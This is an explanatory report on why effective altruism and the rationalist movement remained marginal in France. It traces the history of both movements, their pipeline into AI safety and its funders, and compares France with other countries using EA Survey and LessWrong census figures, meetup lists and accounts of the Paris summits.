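# Why effective altruism and rationalism remained marginal in France

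## The two movements, their route into AI safety, and the explanations for France

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good for the resources spent. The rationalist movement is a community of bloggers and their readers who study how to reason well, and who worried about advanced AI long before most computer scientists did. The two movements overlap heavily, and both developed in English, mainly around Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area. Both stayed small in France, but in Britain and the United States they supplied many of the first people and much of the first money in AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems.

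### Effective altruism

The *History of effective altruism* on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, begins with the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. In his 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence and Morality", Singer asked readers to imagine passing a child who is drowning in a shallow pond. Most people would think they had to wade in, even if it ruined a good suit. Singer argued that the rescuer has this duty because they can prevent something terrible with a small sacrifice. Because distance changes neither the harm nor the sacrifice, he concluded that a person who can save a stranger abroad by giving up a luxury ought to do so. The argument does not depend on utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for everyone's wellbeing. But Singer is a utilitarian, and the movement developed in close contact with other utilitarians. Toby Ord and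 William MacAskill, the Oxford philosophers who founded several of its main organisations, had both been active on Felificia, an online utilitarian forum.

Singer left open which charities deserve the money. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who worked in finance, looked for data on what charities achieve, often found nothing useful, and in 2007 set up GiveWell to do the research full time. In 2009 Ord, MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Ord had calculated that if it cost about £24 to cure one person of blindness, a professor who went on living like a student could cure some 42,000 people over a lifetime. Sixty-four people joined in the first year. In 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and is named after the length of a working life. Giving What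 We Can and 80,000 Hours needed a parent organisation with legal status before they could pay staff. Seventeen people voted on its name, and "Centre for Effective Altruism" won. Nobody had intended the name for public use, but the whole movement came to be called effective altruism.

The movement's roots are not entirely English-speaking. Its work on poverty draws a good deal on the economists who began testing aid programmes with randomised trials in the 1990s. One of the best known, Esther Duflo, is French, though she made her name at MIT.

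From about 2015, the leading organisations stressed careers more and donations less. By then billionaires had committed large sums, and people with the right skills had become scarcer than money. AI safety fitted the new emphasis well because it had a fairly small funding gap and needed a lot of technical talent. *EA Summit*, the invitation to a one-day event in Paris on 5 December 2026, presents careers and projects, alongside donations, as ways to help.

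### The rationalist movement

The rationalist movement began in the 2000s around the group blog Overcoming Bias. It is unrelated to the philosophy of Descartes or the French secularist tradition of *rationalisme*. In 2009 one of the blog's writers, Eliezer Yudkowsky, launched a spin-off, LessWrong, whose founding texts are a long series of his essays on probability and the systematic errors of human judgement. Readers went there to learn how to hold more accurate beliefs and act on them. Scott Alexander, a Bay Area psychiatrist, started a second influential blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2013 and replaced it with Astral Codex Ten (ACX) in 2021. Twice a year ACX advertises reader meetups around the world.

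AI was a concern from the start. Yudkowsky had founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and he feared that a machine far better than people at reaching its goals would be a disaster if those goals were slightly wrong. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case to a wider public in *Superintelligence* (2014). By then the two movements shared conferences. Staff from Yudkowsky's institute, GiveWell and 80,000 Hours attended a seven-day summit in the Bay Area in 2013, where Singer was among the speakers. In the effective altruists' 2014 survey, 39% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, a share that fell to single digits by 2024.

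### From first contact to a job

People in the field call the steps by which newcomers become professionals a pipeline. Newcomers usually first encounter the field through a blog, a book or a student group. They then take a reading course or workshop, usually with others at the same stage. Next, a small private grant or a paid fellowship funds a few months to try the work. Those who do well join a nonprofit, a grantmaker or an AI company, or start an organisation.

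*The case for AI safety capacity building work* collects the stories of people who took this route. Asya, who wrote it, works for Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of the pipeline, on the team that pays for such programmes. Someone gave Marius a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He later began a doctorate in machine learning, took a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022 to do safety research on the side, then paused the doctorate for MATS, a programme that gives newcomers a research mentor. He left MATS convinced that nobody was testing AI models for deception, and founded Apollo to do it. Catherine found 80,000 Hours through a web search before university, joined the effective altruism group at Oxford, argued about AI with friends there, and applied for a summer fellowship because someone in the group told her to. She then did a second fellowship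 and applied to Coefficient Giving. Ryan read LessWrong at school but didn't expect powerful AI any time soon. He took the idea seriously only when he met it again through effective altruism, and he now co-leads MATS.

In 2023, Asya's team asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or looked likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers, with no list to choose from. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named the movement's conferences. For individual writers' work, the figures were 11% for Yudkowsky, 4% for Singer and 3% for Scott Alexander. About 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team itself was funding. The team ran the survey partly to judge its own grants, and it questioned people who were already in the field or close to it, so the figures cannot show how many would have arrived without help. They do suggest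 that reading alone was seldom enough to bring people into the field. Asya guesses that meeting others in person turns an abstract interest into a career that someone might really choose.

If that guess is right, France could have plenty of LessWrong readers and still produce few safety researchers. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* lists student groups among the main ways into the field, but warns that they "easily fall apart without strong organisers". France does have a version of this pipeline in EffiSciences, an association founded in 2022 that runs AI safety courses and bootcamps for students.

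### Who pays

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017), and became independent in June 2017. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), the couple has given over $4 billion through it across all causes, and it has supported AI safety since 2015. Asya's team alone gave more than $150 million in 2025. Its grants go to university groups, courses, MATS, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, so one couple's fortune helps fund nearly every step of the pipeline. Smaller sums come from the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. The FTX Foundation was another important source until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt in late 2022.

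These funders do give to French projects, so a shortage of French donors need not leave those projects short of money. The national association, Altruisme Efficace France (AEF, or EA France in English), hired professional translators with a grant from Open Philanthropy. A French AI safety centre whose head of operations co-founded AEF has asked for private grants on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund.

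### Four usual explanations

Language is the most obvious possible explanation. Most of the movements' material is in English, and Elsey and Moss suggest in *EA Survey 2024* that people in English-speaking countries were its natural early readers. Perret, a French organiser, writes about AI alignment in French to lower the barrier. If language is the main obstacle, French translations should bring people in, and the movements should be similarly marginal in other countries where people's English is weak. French engineers who read English every day should also join about as readily as Dutch ones.

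The German experience complicates the test. In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*, Todd argued that a bad first impression is hard to undo and that most translation should wait. He thought French "relatively safe", though probably still worth delaying. A member of the movement's German foundation agreed. Books by MacAskill and Singer had come out in German while the more advanced material stayed in English, and organisers then struggled to persuade people that effective altruism was about more than donating. A French translation could likewise disappoint because the wrong text was translated, so its failure would not entirely rule out language as an explanation.

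One explanation is that the French expect the state to do what charities do elsewhere, and so give less. If so, fundraisers for cost-effective charities should raise little in France even when donors get a tax reduction, French groups should depend on foreign grants, and other countries with large welfare states should also have weak movements. Norway seems to contradict the last prediction, since its main student group has been strong for ten years. The premise is also less certain than it once was. Alliance magazine's *It's an auspicious moment for philanthropy in France* puts French giving at €7.5 billion in 2015, and reports that gifts deductible from income tax rose by 70% between 2006 and 2015. Peretz (2012) interviewed four scholars who think the old contrast between French and American philanthropy no longer holds.

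State research funding would hold the movements back at the stage when people look for research jobs. French researchers look mostly to public bodies for posts and money. A mathematician with a permanent state post has little use for a six-month private grant, and a young one who wants such a post may not risk taking the grant. This explanation cannot account for empty meetups, since it implies that French student groups and courses should fill up normally. Their graduates should then find no positions in AI safety, except where a university or a public institute takes up the subject itself.

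If distrust comes from objections to utilitarian ideas, the critics should be people who know what Singer wrote, and a presentation that leaves him out should be better received. If it comes from objections to an Anglo-American import, a French organisation with the same aims and a French name should outgrow the official one. If Germany is any guide, neither objection is a full explanation. Articles there often bring up Singer's views on infanticide, yet only the United States and Britain have more respondents in Elsey and Moss's survey. Italy and Spain are less useful comparisons because, although some European organisers sense the same hostility there as in France, English proficiency is not high in either country, so either language or distrust could explain a weak movement.

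### Three rivals

France may simply have started late, with too few people. The best argument for this view is Estonia, which has just over a million inhabitants but 1.9% of the survey's respondents. When readers of *Number of EAs per capita by country* asked the Estonian organisers how they had done it, they described no special method, only the standard courses and events. One of them credited luck in finding a few active organisers early. If this view is right, French numbers should rise when paid organisers arrive and fall when they leave, and France should resemble other countries at the same age. But a country with little interest in effective altruism will also produce few organisers, so growth supports this view only if the staff came first.

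A second possible explanation is that French people who might have joined the rationalists already had a movement that suited them. *Zététique*, the French scientific-scepticism movement, tests paranormal and pseudoscientific claims and teaches critical thinking. If it took rationalism's place, the people who would go to an ACX meetup in London should be in sceptics' groups in France, and should know of LessWrong but feel no need for it. If they have never heard of LessWrong, this explanation is much weaker. It also does little to explain why effective altruism remained marginal, because *zététique* does not tell anyone where to give money.

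Another possible explanation is emigration, since France may produce effective altruists and lose them to London, California or Geneva. If so, surveys should count many more members born in France than living there, and French names should be common in organisations abroad. Elsey and Moss found that 62% of respondents in Switzerland came from another country, most often Germany, followed by France. They also found that at least a third of respondents in France were students, one of the two highest shares of any country. The share would be high if members left after graduating, but also if the movement were simply young.

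### What "marginal" is measured against

Effective altruism is small everywhere. The *History* cites a 2019 estimate of about 2,300 highly engaged members worldwide, and between 4,700 and 10,000 members in all. Whether the French movement, with 1.6 full-time paid organisers, is marginal therefore depends on which countries it is compared with. Germany, with 7.0% of the survey's respondents, and the Netherlands, with 5.8%, are fairer comparisons than the United States (34.4%) and Britain (13.5%), where the movement began. Germany and the Netherlands both took it up in a second language, and the Netherlands has only about a quarter of France's population.

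Membership per head is also hard to compare between countries. *Number of EAs per capita by country* used the 2022 survey, and its chart put northern and western Europe roughly level with the English-speaking countries. But the chart left out every country below a minimum number of respondents, and a reader who grouped countries into English-speaking and other got a very different result. Another reader found that national income per head accounted for most of the variation. In small countries, one or two respondents can change the ranking, and an energetic organiser can get nearly every member to answer the survey. Conference attendance is also an unreliable measure. The United States ranked 24th per head at one London conference, presumably because Americans have their own conferences.

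Much of the remaining evidence comes from organisers' accounts of their own work. EA France's *EA Summit 2025 Paris retrospective* is a candid example. The event drew 240 people, including speakers and crew, and the 73 who returned the feedback form rated it 6.1 out of 7 on average. The organisers also report that newsletter subscriptions barely moved and that they could not tell whether the event had been worth its cost. The feedback form reached only people who came, and the membership surveys likewise reach only people already involved, while most of the seven explanations concern people who heard of these movements and stayed away, or who never heard of them.

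## Altruisme Efficace France and its size compared with other countries

### The association and its local groups

Tom Adamczewski published a French introduction to effective altruism, *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?*, on his blog in July 2016. For some years afterwards, there was little sign of French organisers on the EA Forum, the movement's main forum. The oldest post in *Effective altruism in French*, the forum's index of French-language material, dates from March 2022 and is about aquatic animals. But the forum is in English, so it is a poor measure of French activity. At least 30 members in France answered Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, part of a regular survey of the movement.

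Florent Berthet, a businessman, co-founded Altruisme Efficace France (AEF), and Giving What We Can has listed him as its operations specialist. His Manifund profile lists him as director at EffiSciences, so at least one AEF founder went on to build up the field of AI safety in particular.

In November 2025, EA France reported 1,500 newsletter subscribers, 140 active participants in its online chat workspace, and just over 60 people at its yearly national retreat. It had 1.6 paid organisers for the whole country. Signing up for a newsletter takes a few seconds, so the chat and retreat figures are a better guide to the number of committed members. Even the 140 chat participants amount to about two people per million inhabitants.

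The few figures for 2026 suggest little change. Altruisme Efficace France (AEF) expected about 65 participants at its retreat of 23–25 October. The programme combined talks, workshops and one-to-one meetings, and the evenings usually include board games and "rationalist" activities such as Hamming circles, in which a small group helps each member with the most important problem in their life. AEF's advert *Internship, Community-Building (2026)* offered a one-year, part-time post to someone early in their career, who would do work that a bigger organisation would divide among several people. They would coach members, work on communications and partnerships, and help to design both the retreat and the year's main public event.

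The local groups outside Paris are tiny. Altruisme Efficace Marseille's *Meetup Marseille* reports that eight people signed up for the first gathering there. Altruisme Efficace France's *Meetup Aix en Provence* records three people at the group's third meetup, which two volunteers hosted. Events in Paris are larger. Eighteen people attended one evening in the series that includes AE Paris' *Effective altruism English-speaking afterwork*, and 45 signed up for another evening that AE Paris organised.

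The Paris evenings in that series take place entirely in English so that people who don't speak French can come. The Aix group also met mainly in English, although most of those who came spoke French. Some of the movement's members in France are therefore foreigners who live there, and a French speaker with weak English would have had trouble joining in at either. At ENSAE, a graduate school of statistics and economics near Paris, the student group uses the nickname "Altef" in conversation and keeps "Altruisme Efficace Ensae" as its full name. In a forum post, remi t described this as a good compromise but had no figures on whether it brought more people in.

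### The Paris summits of 2025 and 2026

AEF's largest attempt to reach a wider public was a one-day summit in central Paris on 13 September 2025, which the Centre for Effective Altruism funded as part of an international series. The summit had 217 participants, not counting speakers and the film crew, and 12 sessions, all in French. AEF wanted an introductory event, unlike the movement's usual conferences, where members come mostly to make contacts. The sessions covered global health, climate change, animal welfare, AI and nuclear weapons. Dangerous pathogens, another of the movement's main concerns, had no session of their own because the organisers couldn't find speakers who understood effective altruism well enough.

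About a hundred of the summit's participants, half the total, were people AEF's staff had never met. Most of them had already come across effective altruism elsewhere. At registration, 89% of all participants claimed at least some familiarity with it and 41% said they knew it really well, though the organisers suspect that many people overestimate their understanding. The number of participants new to the staff was large compared with the 140 active members in the chat workspace, which suggests that AEF's regular activities reach only part of the French audience for effective altruism.

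Reaching people with no previous contact was harder. AEF spent €456 on LinkedIn and Instagram advertisements, which were shown tens of thousands of times and sent hundreds of visitors to the event's page. No applicant mentioned the advertisements when asked how they had heard of the summit. People came through word of mouth, the newsletter, neighbouring communities and earlier events. Two thirds of those who filled in the feedback form lived in the Paris region, which has under a fifth of the country's population.

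Participants paid €3,978 in fees, which covered 9.9% of the expenses. The event cost about €40,000, or €185 per participant. If the 11% who said they had no familiarity with the movement attended at the same rate as everyone else, there were about 24 of them, and the event cost nearly €1,700 per complete newcomer. That is a harsh measure, since the summit was also for people with a vague idea of the movement. The project took about 478 paid hours instead of the planned 400, which is nearly 14 weeks of full-time work at 35 hours a week. Only part of that time came out of the event's budget, so the €40,000 leaves out some of the labour.

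That effort had modest results, at least at first. Besides the handful of extra newsletter subscriptions, AEF saw a strong but temporary rise in website traffic and small increases in applications for its introductory programme, activity in the chat workspace and attendance at Paris social evenings. Applications for the retreat six weeks later fell slightly, perhaps because the two events were too close together. Eighteen people asked to join the directory of High Impact Professionals, an organisation for people who want to put their careers to better use. AEF published these results less than eight weeks after the summit, too early to see many job changes or large donations. The organisers think most of the value may lie in a stronger reputation for effective altruism in France, but they concede that this is very hard to track.

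AEF changed the format for its second summit, on 5 December 2026. *EA Summit* lists sessions in both French and English, with subtitles for the opening and closing, and AEF is inviting both existing members and newcomers. The programme centres on members' accounts of how they chose their careers and causes. This may be a response to the 2025 summit, which one participant found too theoretical and after which the organisers regretted not saying more about the movement's achievements. AEF has not yet published attendance figures.

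### How France compares

Almost all comparisons between countries rely on the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs with support from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Respondents are not a random sample, because they answer after someone passes them the link and they already follow the movement. The survey also counts people by where they live, so the French figure includes foreigners living in France and excludes French people living abroad.

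Per-capita figures are also less reliable for small countries. In *Number of EAs per capita by country*, Stefan Schubert cited an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The American counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are rural, and so are those with the highest, because rural counties have so few inhabitants that a case or two can change the rate substantially. Similarly, one extra respondent in Iceland adds more than two respondents per million people, while one in France adds about 0.015.

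David Moss, who works on the survey, noted in the discussion below *EA Survey 2024* that many countries go from the top ten per head in one year to no respondents in another. He thinks leaving out countries with few respondents does not solve this, because it also removes small countries that consistently do well or badly. The rankings are still reasonably well correlated from year to year, so they are not pure noise. France has some 68 million people, so chance matters much less there than in Iceland or Luxembourg, and a low French figure would need another explanation.

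The ranking of countries by total respondents shows that the French figure is low. In 2024 the Netherlands ranked fourth with 5.8%, so France had a smaller share despite having nearly four times the population. France also ranked below the Netherlands in attendance at the 2024 London edition of EA Global, the movement's main conference series. *Number of EAs per capita by country* lists the Netherlands fourth there too, with 61 people. The table's figures for France, Italy and Spain are upper limits based on these rankings, and the real figures may be much lower.

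| Country | Population (millions, rounded) | Share of survey respondents, 2024 | Percentage points per 10 million people | Attendees, EA Global London 2024 | Attendees per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 18 | 5.8% | 3.2 | 61 | 3.4 |
| Britain | 69 | 13.5% | 2.0 | 675 | 9.8 |
| United States | 340 | 34.4% | 1.0 | 214 | 0.6 |
| Germany | 84 | 7.0% | 0.8 | 95 | 1.1 |
| France | 68 | under 5.8% | under 0.9 | at most 61 | at most 0.9 |
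| Italy | 59 | under 5.8% | under 1.0 | at most 61 | at most 1.1 |
| Spain | 49 | under 5.8% | under 1.2 | at most 61 | at most 1.3 |

Relative to population, France has at most about a quarter as many effective altruists as the Netherlands. The 2024 survey results are consistent with France roughly equalling Germany per head, but only if France came just behind the Netherlands. The 2020 survey gives a tighter limit. Canada came fifth that year with 4%, and France was somewhere below it. Germany had 7%, so France had at most about 70% as many effective altruists per head as Germany.

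Germany also leads France in the London figures, even though Paris is little more than two hours from London by train. These figures may overstate France's relative size, because Germans and Dutch people might skip London when they can attend a conference at home. OscarD, who started the thread, raised this possibility but expected the effect to be small. Both countries hold larger events than France. *Upcoming conferences* lists Berlin among the three-day regional conferences for 2026, and Paris among the one-day summits, with Warsaw, Geneva and Lusaka. EA Netherlands' *The lineup for EAGxAmsterdam 2025 is here* reported over 700 applications, before the deadline, for a three-day conference in December 2025. Not all applicants attend, and that conference welcomed visitors from all over Europe, but the Paris summit had fewer than 300 registrations, of which 23% were no-shows.

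National income predicted most of the variation in the 2022 survey, but it seems to explain only part of the French position at most. On the plot that one reader added to *Number of EAs per capita by country*, Estonia, New Zealand, Israel and Britain had more members than their incomes would suggest, and the United States had fewer. The Netherlands is richer than France, so income may account for some of the Dutch lead. But France is much richer than Estonia and not far behind Britain, and both are well ahead of it in members per capita. The plot included only countries with at least 25 respondents, so it doesn't show how well income predicts membership where the movement barely exists.

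The same thread gives a rough idea of how much language matters. Among the rich countries of the OECD, the English-speaking ones had 4.03 effective altruists per million people and the others 2.96. If language caused the whole difference, it would reduce membership in a typical rich non-English-speaking country by about a quarter. France's gap with the Netherlands is several times larger. The Dutch speak unusually good English, so language may still contribute to the gap, but a language barrier of ordinary size would not be enough to explain it.

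### Students in the survey and at the summit

In the 2024 survey, students made up at least a third of French respondents, compared with 28.2% in Europe as a whole. In 2020, by contrast, France was the only mainland European country with 30 or more respondents where students were not overrepresented. The average share of students then was 34.1% across all countries and 47.2% in Europe. A French share of about a third would fit both surveys, so it is quite possible that the French movement hardly changed while the share of students fell elsewhere.

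At the 2025 summit, by contrast, only 3.9% of the 73 people who filled in AEF's feedback form called themselves students, which is two or three people. Forms from a few more students could have doubled the percentage, but could hardly have brought it near a third. Among people who gave a single occupation, 48% were employees, 23% were entrepreneurs and 14% were looking for work. There were also more people around retirement age than AEF usually sees.

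Price is unlikely to have kept students away, because the standard ticket cost €20 and anyone could ask to come free. The date may have, since mid-September is the start of the French academic year. Advertising on LinkedIn, which would favour people with jobs, probably doesn't explain the difference, because it seems to have attracted nobody. A simpler explanation is that the survey and the summit reached different groups. Students who have joined a campus group or taken a course are likely to receive the survey link, and they have little need for an introductory day. Someone who left university ten years ago has fewer ways to get involved, and a public event is one of them.

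*EA Survey 2024* describes members of the Dutch movement as relatively old given how long they have been involved in effective altruism, and few of them are students, which suggests that many joined when they were already working. The Paris audience suggests that there are people like this in France too. A movement that recruits mainly on campus would miss them, and would have to replace its members each time a class graduates and moves away.

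### Late start or too few organisers?

A late start explains little about France's small share unless something also slowed the country down afterwards, because most of continental Europe started late too. Among respondents to the 2020 survey who had joined in the earliest years, between 85% and 91% lived in the United States or Britain, while at least half of those who had joined since 2017 lived elsewhere. The Netherlands was not among the top five countries in 2020, so its share was then no higher than Canada's 4%. Four years later it had 5.8% and had overtaken both Canada and Australia. Dutch organisers may have become better at getting members to answer the survey, but that is unlikely to explain the whole rise. France was also below 4% in 2020 and has not caught up in the same way.

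A lack of organisers might explain the difference. Estonia is the usual example of what a few organisers can achieve. It accounted for 1.9% of survey respondents in 2024, with a population about a fiftieth the size of France's. A former organiser credited Richard Annilo with most of this success, but Annilo attributed it to luck rather than method, and joked that the Estonians had also managed to make their members fill in the survey.

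Estonia's success may also have other causes. Annilo recalled that most people on the introductory course accepted the ideas almost at once and already knew about animal welfare and global health, so the public may have been unusually receptive. Another reader pointed to the country's large technology sector. Julia Wise suspected that Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to both movements, had contributed to the success. The former organiser answered that, as far as he knew, Tallinn had not given significant money to build the movement in Estonia itself. Tallinn's example may still have made the movement respectable there, and no French donor of comparable fame has done the same in France.

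Even if the organisers deserve the credit, Estonia's example has limited relevance to France because France has a much larger population. If an equally gifted team had recruited as many people in France as the Estonians did at home, those recruits would make up the same 1.9% of the survey, but relative to France's 68 million people they would come to about a third of the German rate. A few energetic friends can put a small country at the top of a per-capita ranking, but in a large country they might be noticed only in the capital.

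France would need many more organisers than Estonia, and it has had very few. In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism began paying people to run local groups, and it made 22 offers worth $623,000 in the first round (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2018). Its *EA Community Building Grants* (2019) lists renewals that included the equivalent of 1.9 full-time organisers for Czechia, which has under 11 million people. At that rate France would have about 12, but in 2025 it had 1.6. Earlier in 2019, French-speaking Geneva had received enough for two full-time organisers for a year, more than AEF had for the whole of France in 2025. No French group was among the renewals that October, but the list covers only one batch of grants, and a French group may have received money at another time.

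The centre, however, scored applicants on their general ability, their understanding of effective altruism and, where relevant, the potential of their group, so countries with promising groups were more likely to get staff. The staff then made those groups stronger. The Czech association, for instance, could already host the retreat for new grantees in September 2018, before most of the grants began. Comparing staff numbers with membership therefore cannot separate the effect of the organisers from the qualities that won them their salaries. New York and Cambridge are better evidence that funders can sometimes create organisers as well as reward existing ones. *CEA's 2020 Annual Review* says that the grants to these two groups would probably not have happened if the centre had not helped to find the people.

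In estimating what its organisers had achieved, the centre credited ten of the 2019 grants with 64 weak cases of impact, 19 moderate ones and three strong ones. Under the rules it had set in 2018, it judged a grant in its first year mainly by how many group members reached at least the interview stage for internships or graduate programmes in the movement's priority areas, and in later years by how many went on to work in those areas. At that rate, paying two or three more organisers in France would not have brought the movement there to the size of the Dutch one within a few years, though the gains might have accumulated over a decade as early recruits became organisers themselves.

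The 2025 summit gives some support to both sides. About a hundred of the people who came were strangers to AEF, which suggests that it had too few organisers to reach those who might be interested. Yet several months' worth of paid work on the event did little for the association's regular activities in the following weeks, which would be surprising if a lack of organising effort were the only obstacle. More staff could have followed up with the people who came, which was difficult for a team already strained by the event. The shortage of organisers therefore seems to be part of the explanation for France, but it is probably also a result of the weak interest it is supposed to explain.

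Groups that applied later also found the grants harder to get. In 2019 the centre raised its standard for new applicants, partly because it had raised less money than expected, and planned to offer only $50,000 to $100,000 in new grants for the rest of that year. Nine groups still received their first grant in 2020. But according to the EA Forum's *EA Community Building Grants*, the programme now funds only groups it already supports, so the volunteers in Marseille or Aix could not get a first salary from it.

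## Rationalist meetups and the French sceptics' movement

### From a Paris café to a monthly group

Altruisme Efficace France has a small paid staff, but the rationalist meetups depend on volunteers and at first had hardly any. In spring 2011, a LessWrong reader who had met only one other reader in the Paris area proposed a gathering in a café near Châtelet. The first announcement, *Paris Meetup Saturday April 30th 2PM*, drew few replies, mostly from people who were on holiday, lived too far away or might come. One person who wanted to come spoke no French and expected to be the "annoying tourist" who made everyone speak English.

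The organiser moved the date to suit visitors, and seven people came on 30 April. According to the second announcement, *Paris Meetup, Saturday April 30th, 2PM*, attendance had more than tripled since the last Paris meetup, so at most two people had come to that one. The seven included an American from Ireland, a Greek from England, a Russian from Switzerland and a Romanian who lived in France, so at most three were French. The American was Scott Alexander, then a medical student who wrote on LessWrong as Yvain. The group discussed the weight of squirrels and the geopolitics of cheeseburgers, and visited the grave of Blaise Pascal, one of the founders of probability theory.

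They did expect to speak some French. In *Paris Meetup Saturday June 25*, the thread for the next gathering, one regular asked for gender-neutral pronouns but was willing to accept male ones because gender-neutral French is awkward. By October 2013 the whole country had a mailing list, though most meetups were in Paris and Lyon, according to *Paris Meetup* (2013). Lyon had become the second French group that summer. LessWrong's weekly summary in June 2013 listed 16 places with regular meetups, and only London, Cambridge and Vienna were in Europe. Berlin and Frankfurt had mailing lists but no regular meetup, so France was not obviously behind Germany at that point.

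Paris later had a monthly meetup for readers of Scott Alexander's blogs. The organisers owned about ten folding stools and asked people to bring more, which gives a rough idea of the group's size. Alexander planned to attend about 15 of the 170 gatherings in Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2021* (2021), and his provisional itinerary included Paris.

Most participants in the monthly group were native French speakers, but large groups usually spoke English. The organisers welcomed people whatever their level of English. The worry about the "annoying tourist" proved reasonable, since a few people who don't speak French are enough to make a whole table switch to English. Using English probably puts off few LessWrong readers, who have already read hundreds of pages in it. It is a bigger problem for the friends or partners they might bring, and for anyone who learned about cognitive biases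 from French videos. Some events have been in French, including an evening of rationalist stories in Paris in early 2024. The Lyon organiser writes announcements in both languages and tells newcomers that most regulars speak both.

### Meetup cities and readers

Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) lists gatherings in five French cities: Dijon, Grenoble, Lyon, Paris and Talence, a suburb of Bordeaux. The blog's autumn 2025 list also included Paris, Lyon and the Bordeaux area, but had Nantes and Toulouse instead of Dijon and Grenoble.

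Outside Paris and Lyon, a listed meetup may consist of one person hoping others will come. The Bordeaux meetup of autumn 2025 drew two people, who arranged to meet again in February 2026. The organiser of the spring gathering in Talence knew of one other person who would probably come. The Nantes organiser had found no trace of an earlier meetup there and asked people to write in advance, mainly to learn whether anyone would come. Other countries also have such meetups. The one in Bergamo was an "interest check", and the organiser in Baghdad had tried several times without anyone coming. Established groups are much larger, with 10 to 30 people at a typical meetup in Sydney.

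The table compares the number of meetup cities with the number of people who answered the LessWrong census, an unofficial survey of the site's users. The population figures are the same rounded ones used earlier for effective altruism.

| Country | ACX meetup cities, spring 2026 | Cities per 10 million people | Census respondents, 2023 | Census respondents, 2024 | Respondents per 10 million people, both years |
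|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 14 | 1.7 | 37 | 16 | 6.3 |
| Britain | 11 | 1.6 | 34 | 19 | 7.7 |
| Spain | 6 | 1.2 | 3 or fewer | 2 or fewer | at most 1.0 |
| Netherlands | 2 | 1.1 | 7 | 4 | 6.1 |
| France | 5 | 0.7 | 17 | 12 | 4.3 |
| Italy | 3 | 0.5 | 3 or fewer | 3 | at most 1.0 |

Relative to population, France has fewer than half as many meetup cities as Germany or Britain, and only Italy has fewer. But counting cities can understate activity in a country as centralised as France, because a large Paris group counts the same as two people in Talence. The count also depends on who volunteers in a given season. Neither Oxford nor Cambridge was on the spring 2026 list, though both almost certainly have readers. The number of cities is a poor guide to the number of readers, since Spain has more meetup cities than France but far fewer census respondents.

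France does better in the census figures. In 2023 and 2024 combined, it had about two thirds as many respondents per head as Germany and about 70% as many as the Netherlands. In 2024 it came fifth in the world, behind the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. The numbers are very small, and combining the two years counts some people twice, because about half of the 2024 respondents had answered an earlier census. France's share rose from 3.1% in 2023 to 4.4% in 2024, but a difference of three or four people would account for the whole rise.

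In the 2022 census, France accounted for 6 of 186 respondents, or 3.2%, but *2022 Survey Results* gives the figure as 6.6%. The percentages for New Zealand, Canada, Russia and Israel are also too high. All five are correct if the total is 91, the number of respondents outside the United States, so whoever calculated them probably left out the Americans by mistake. The corrected French share is much the same as in 2023. Four people in 2022 gave French as their main language, compared with eight who gave German.

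The blog's own survey is much larger, with 5,975 respondents according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025). A reader who looked up the countries commented on the blog that Germany, France and Israel together accounted for 8.6% of respondents, or just over 500 people. If the three countries divided as they did in the 2024 LessWrong census, about 200 of those people lived in France. This is a guess, but if it is right, more people in France answered an American blogger's long questionnaire than take an active part in AEF's online chat.

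The most informative comparison is with the Netherlands, which France trails by much less among LessWrong readers than among effective altruists, even allowing for the tiny Dutch sample. If English were the main obstacle in France, it should have kept people away from LessWrong's long, often technical essays at least as much as from effective altruism. Something else must have held back effective altruism in particular.

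French readers also seem less likely than German readers to form groups. France has about two thirds as many census respondents per head as Germany, but well under half as many meetup cities. This is partly because Paris draws people away from other French cities, and partly because German organisers have more of a national network. The organiser in Kassel, for instance, runs a chat group with news of meetups in many German cities and of weekends for ACX readers, and Berlin hosts LessWrong's yearly European weekend. In the 2023 census, 60% of respondents across all countries had never been to a meetup, but French readers have fewer chances to make the personal contact that Asya thinks leads to careers in the field.

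### The French sceptics

People in France who cared about good reasoning had their own organisations long before LessWrong. The physician Henri Roger and the physicist Paul Langevin founded the Union rationaliste in 1930 to spread the methods of science among the public, and it has also defended secularism. In 1968 the journalist Michel Rouzé founded the Association française pour l'information scientifique (AFIS). Its magazine, *Science et pseudo-sciences*, covers astrology and alternative medicine, but also public disputes over genetically modified crops, pesticides and nuclear power. These disputes have made AFIS enemies. In *Les Gardiens de la raison* (2020), the journalists Stéphane Foucart and Stéphane Horel and the sociologist Sylvain Laurens argued that industrial lobbies had found useful allies among the defenders of science, including AFIS, which rejected the charge.

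*Zététique* takes its name from a Greek word for seeking. Henri Broch, a biophysicist at the University of Nice, gave the word its present French meaning and taught the subject there. From 1987 to 2002 Broch, the magician Gérard Majax and the immunologist Jacques Theodor offered a prize, which eventually reached €200,000, to anyone who could demonstrate a paranormal power under controlled conditions. More than 250 people applied and nobody won. Grenoble became a second centre. Richard Monvoisin, who wrote a doctoral thesis on teaching *zététique*, helped found the collective Cortecs there in 2010. It produces teaching material on critical thinking and trains teachers and doctoral students to use it.

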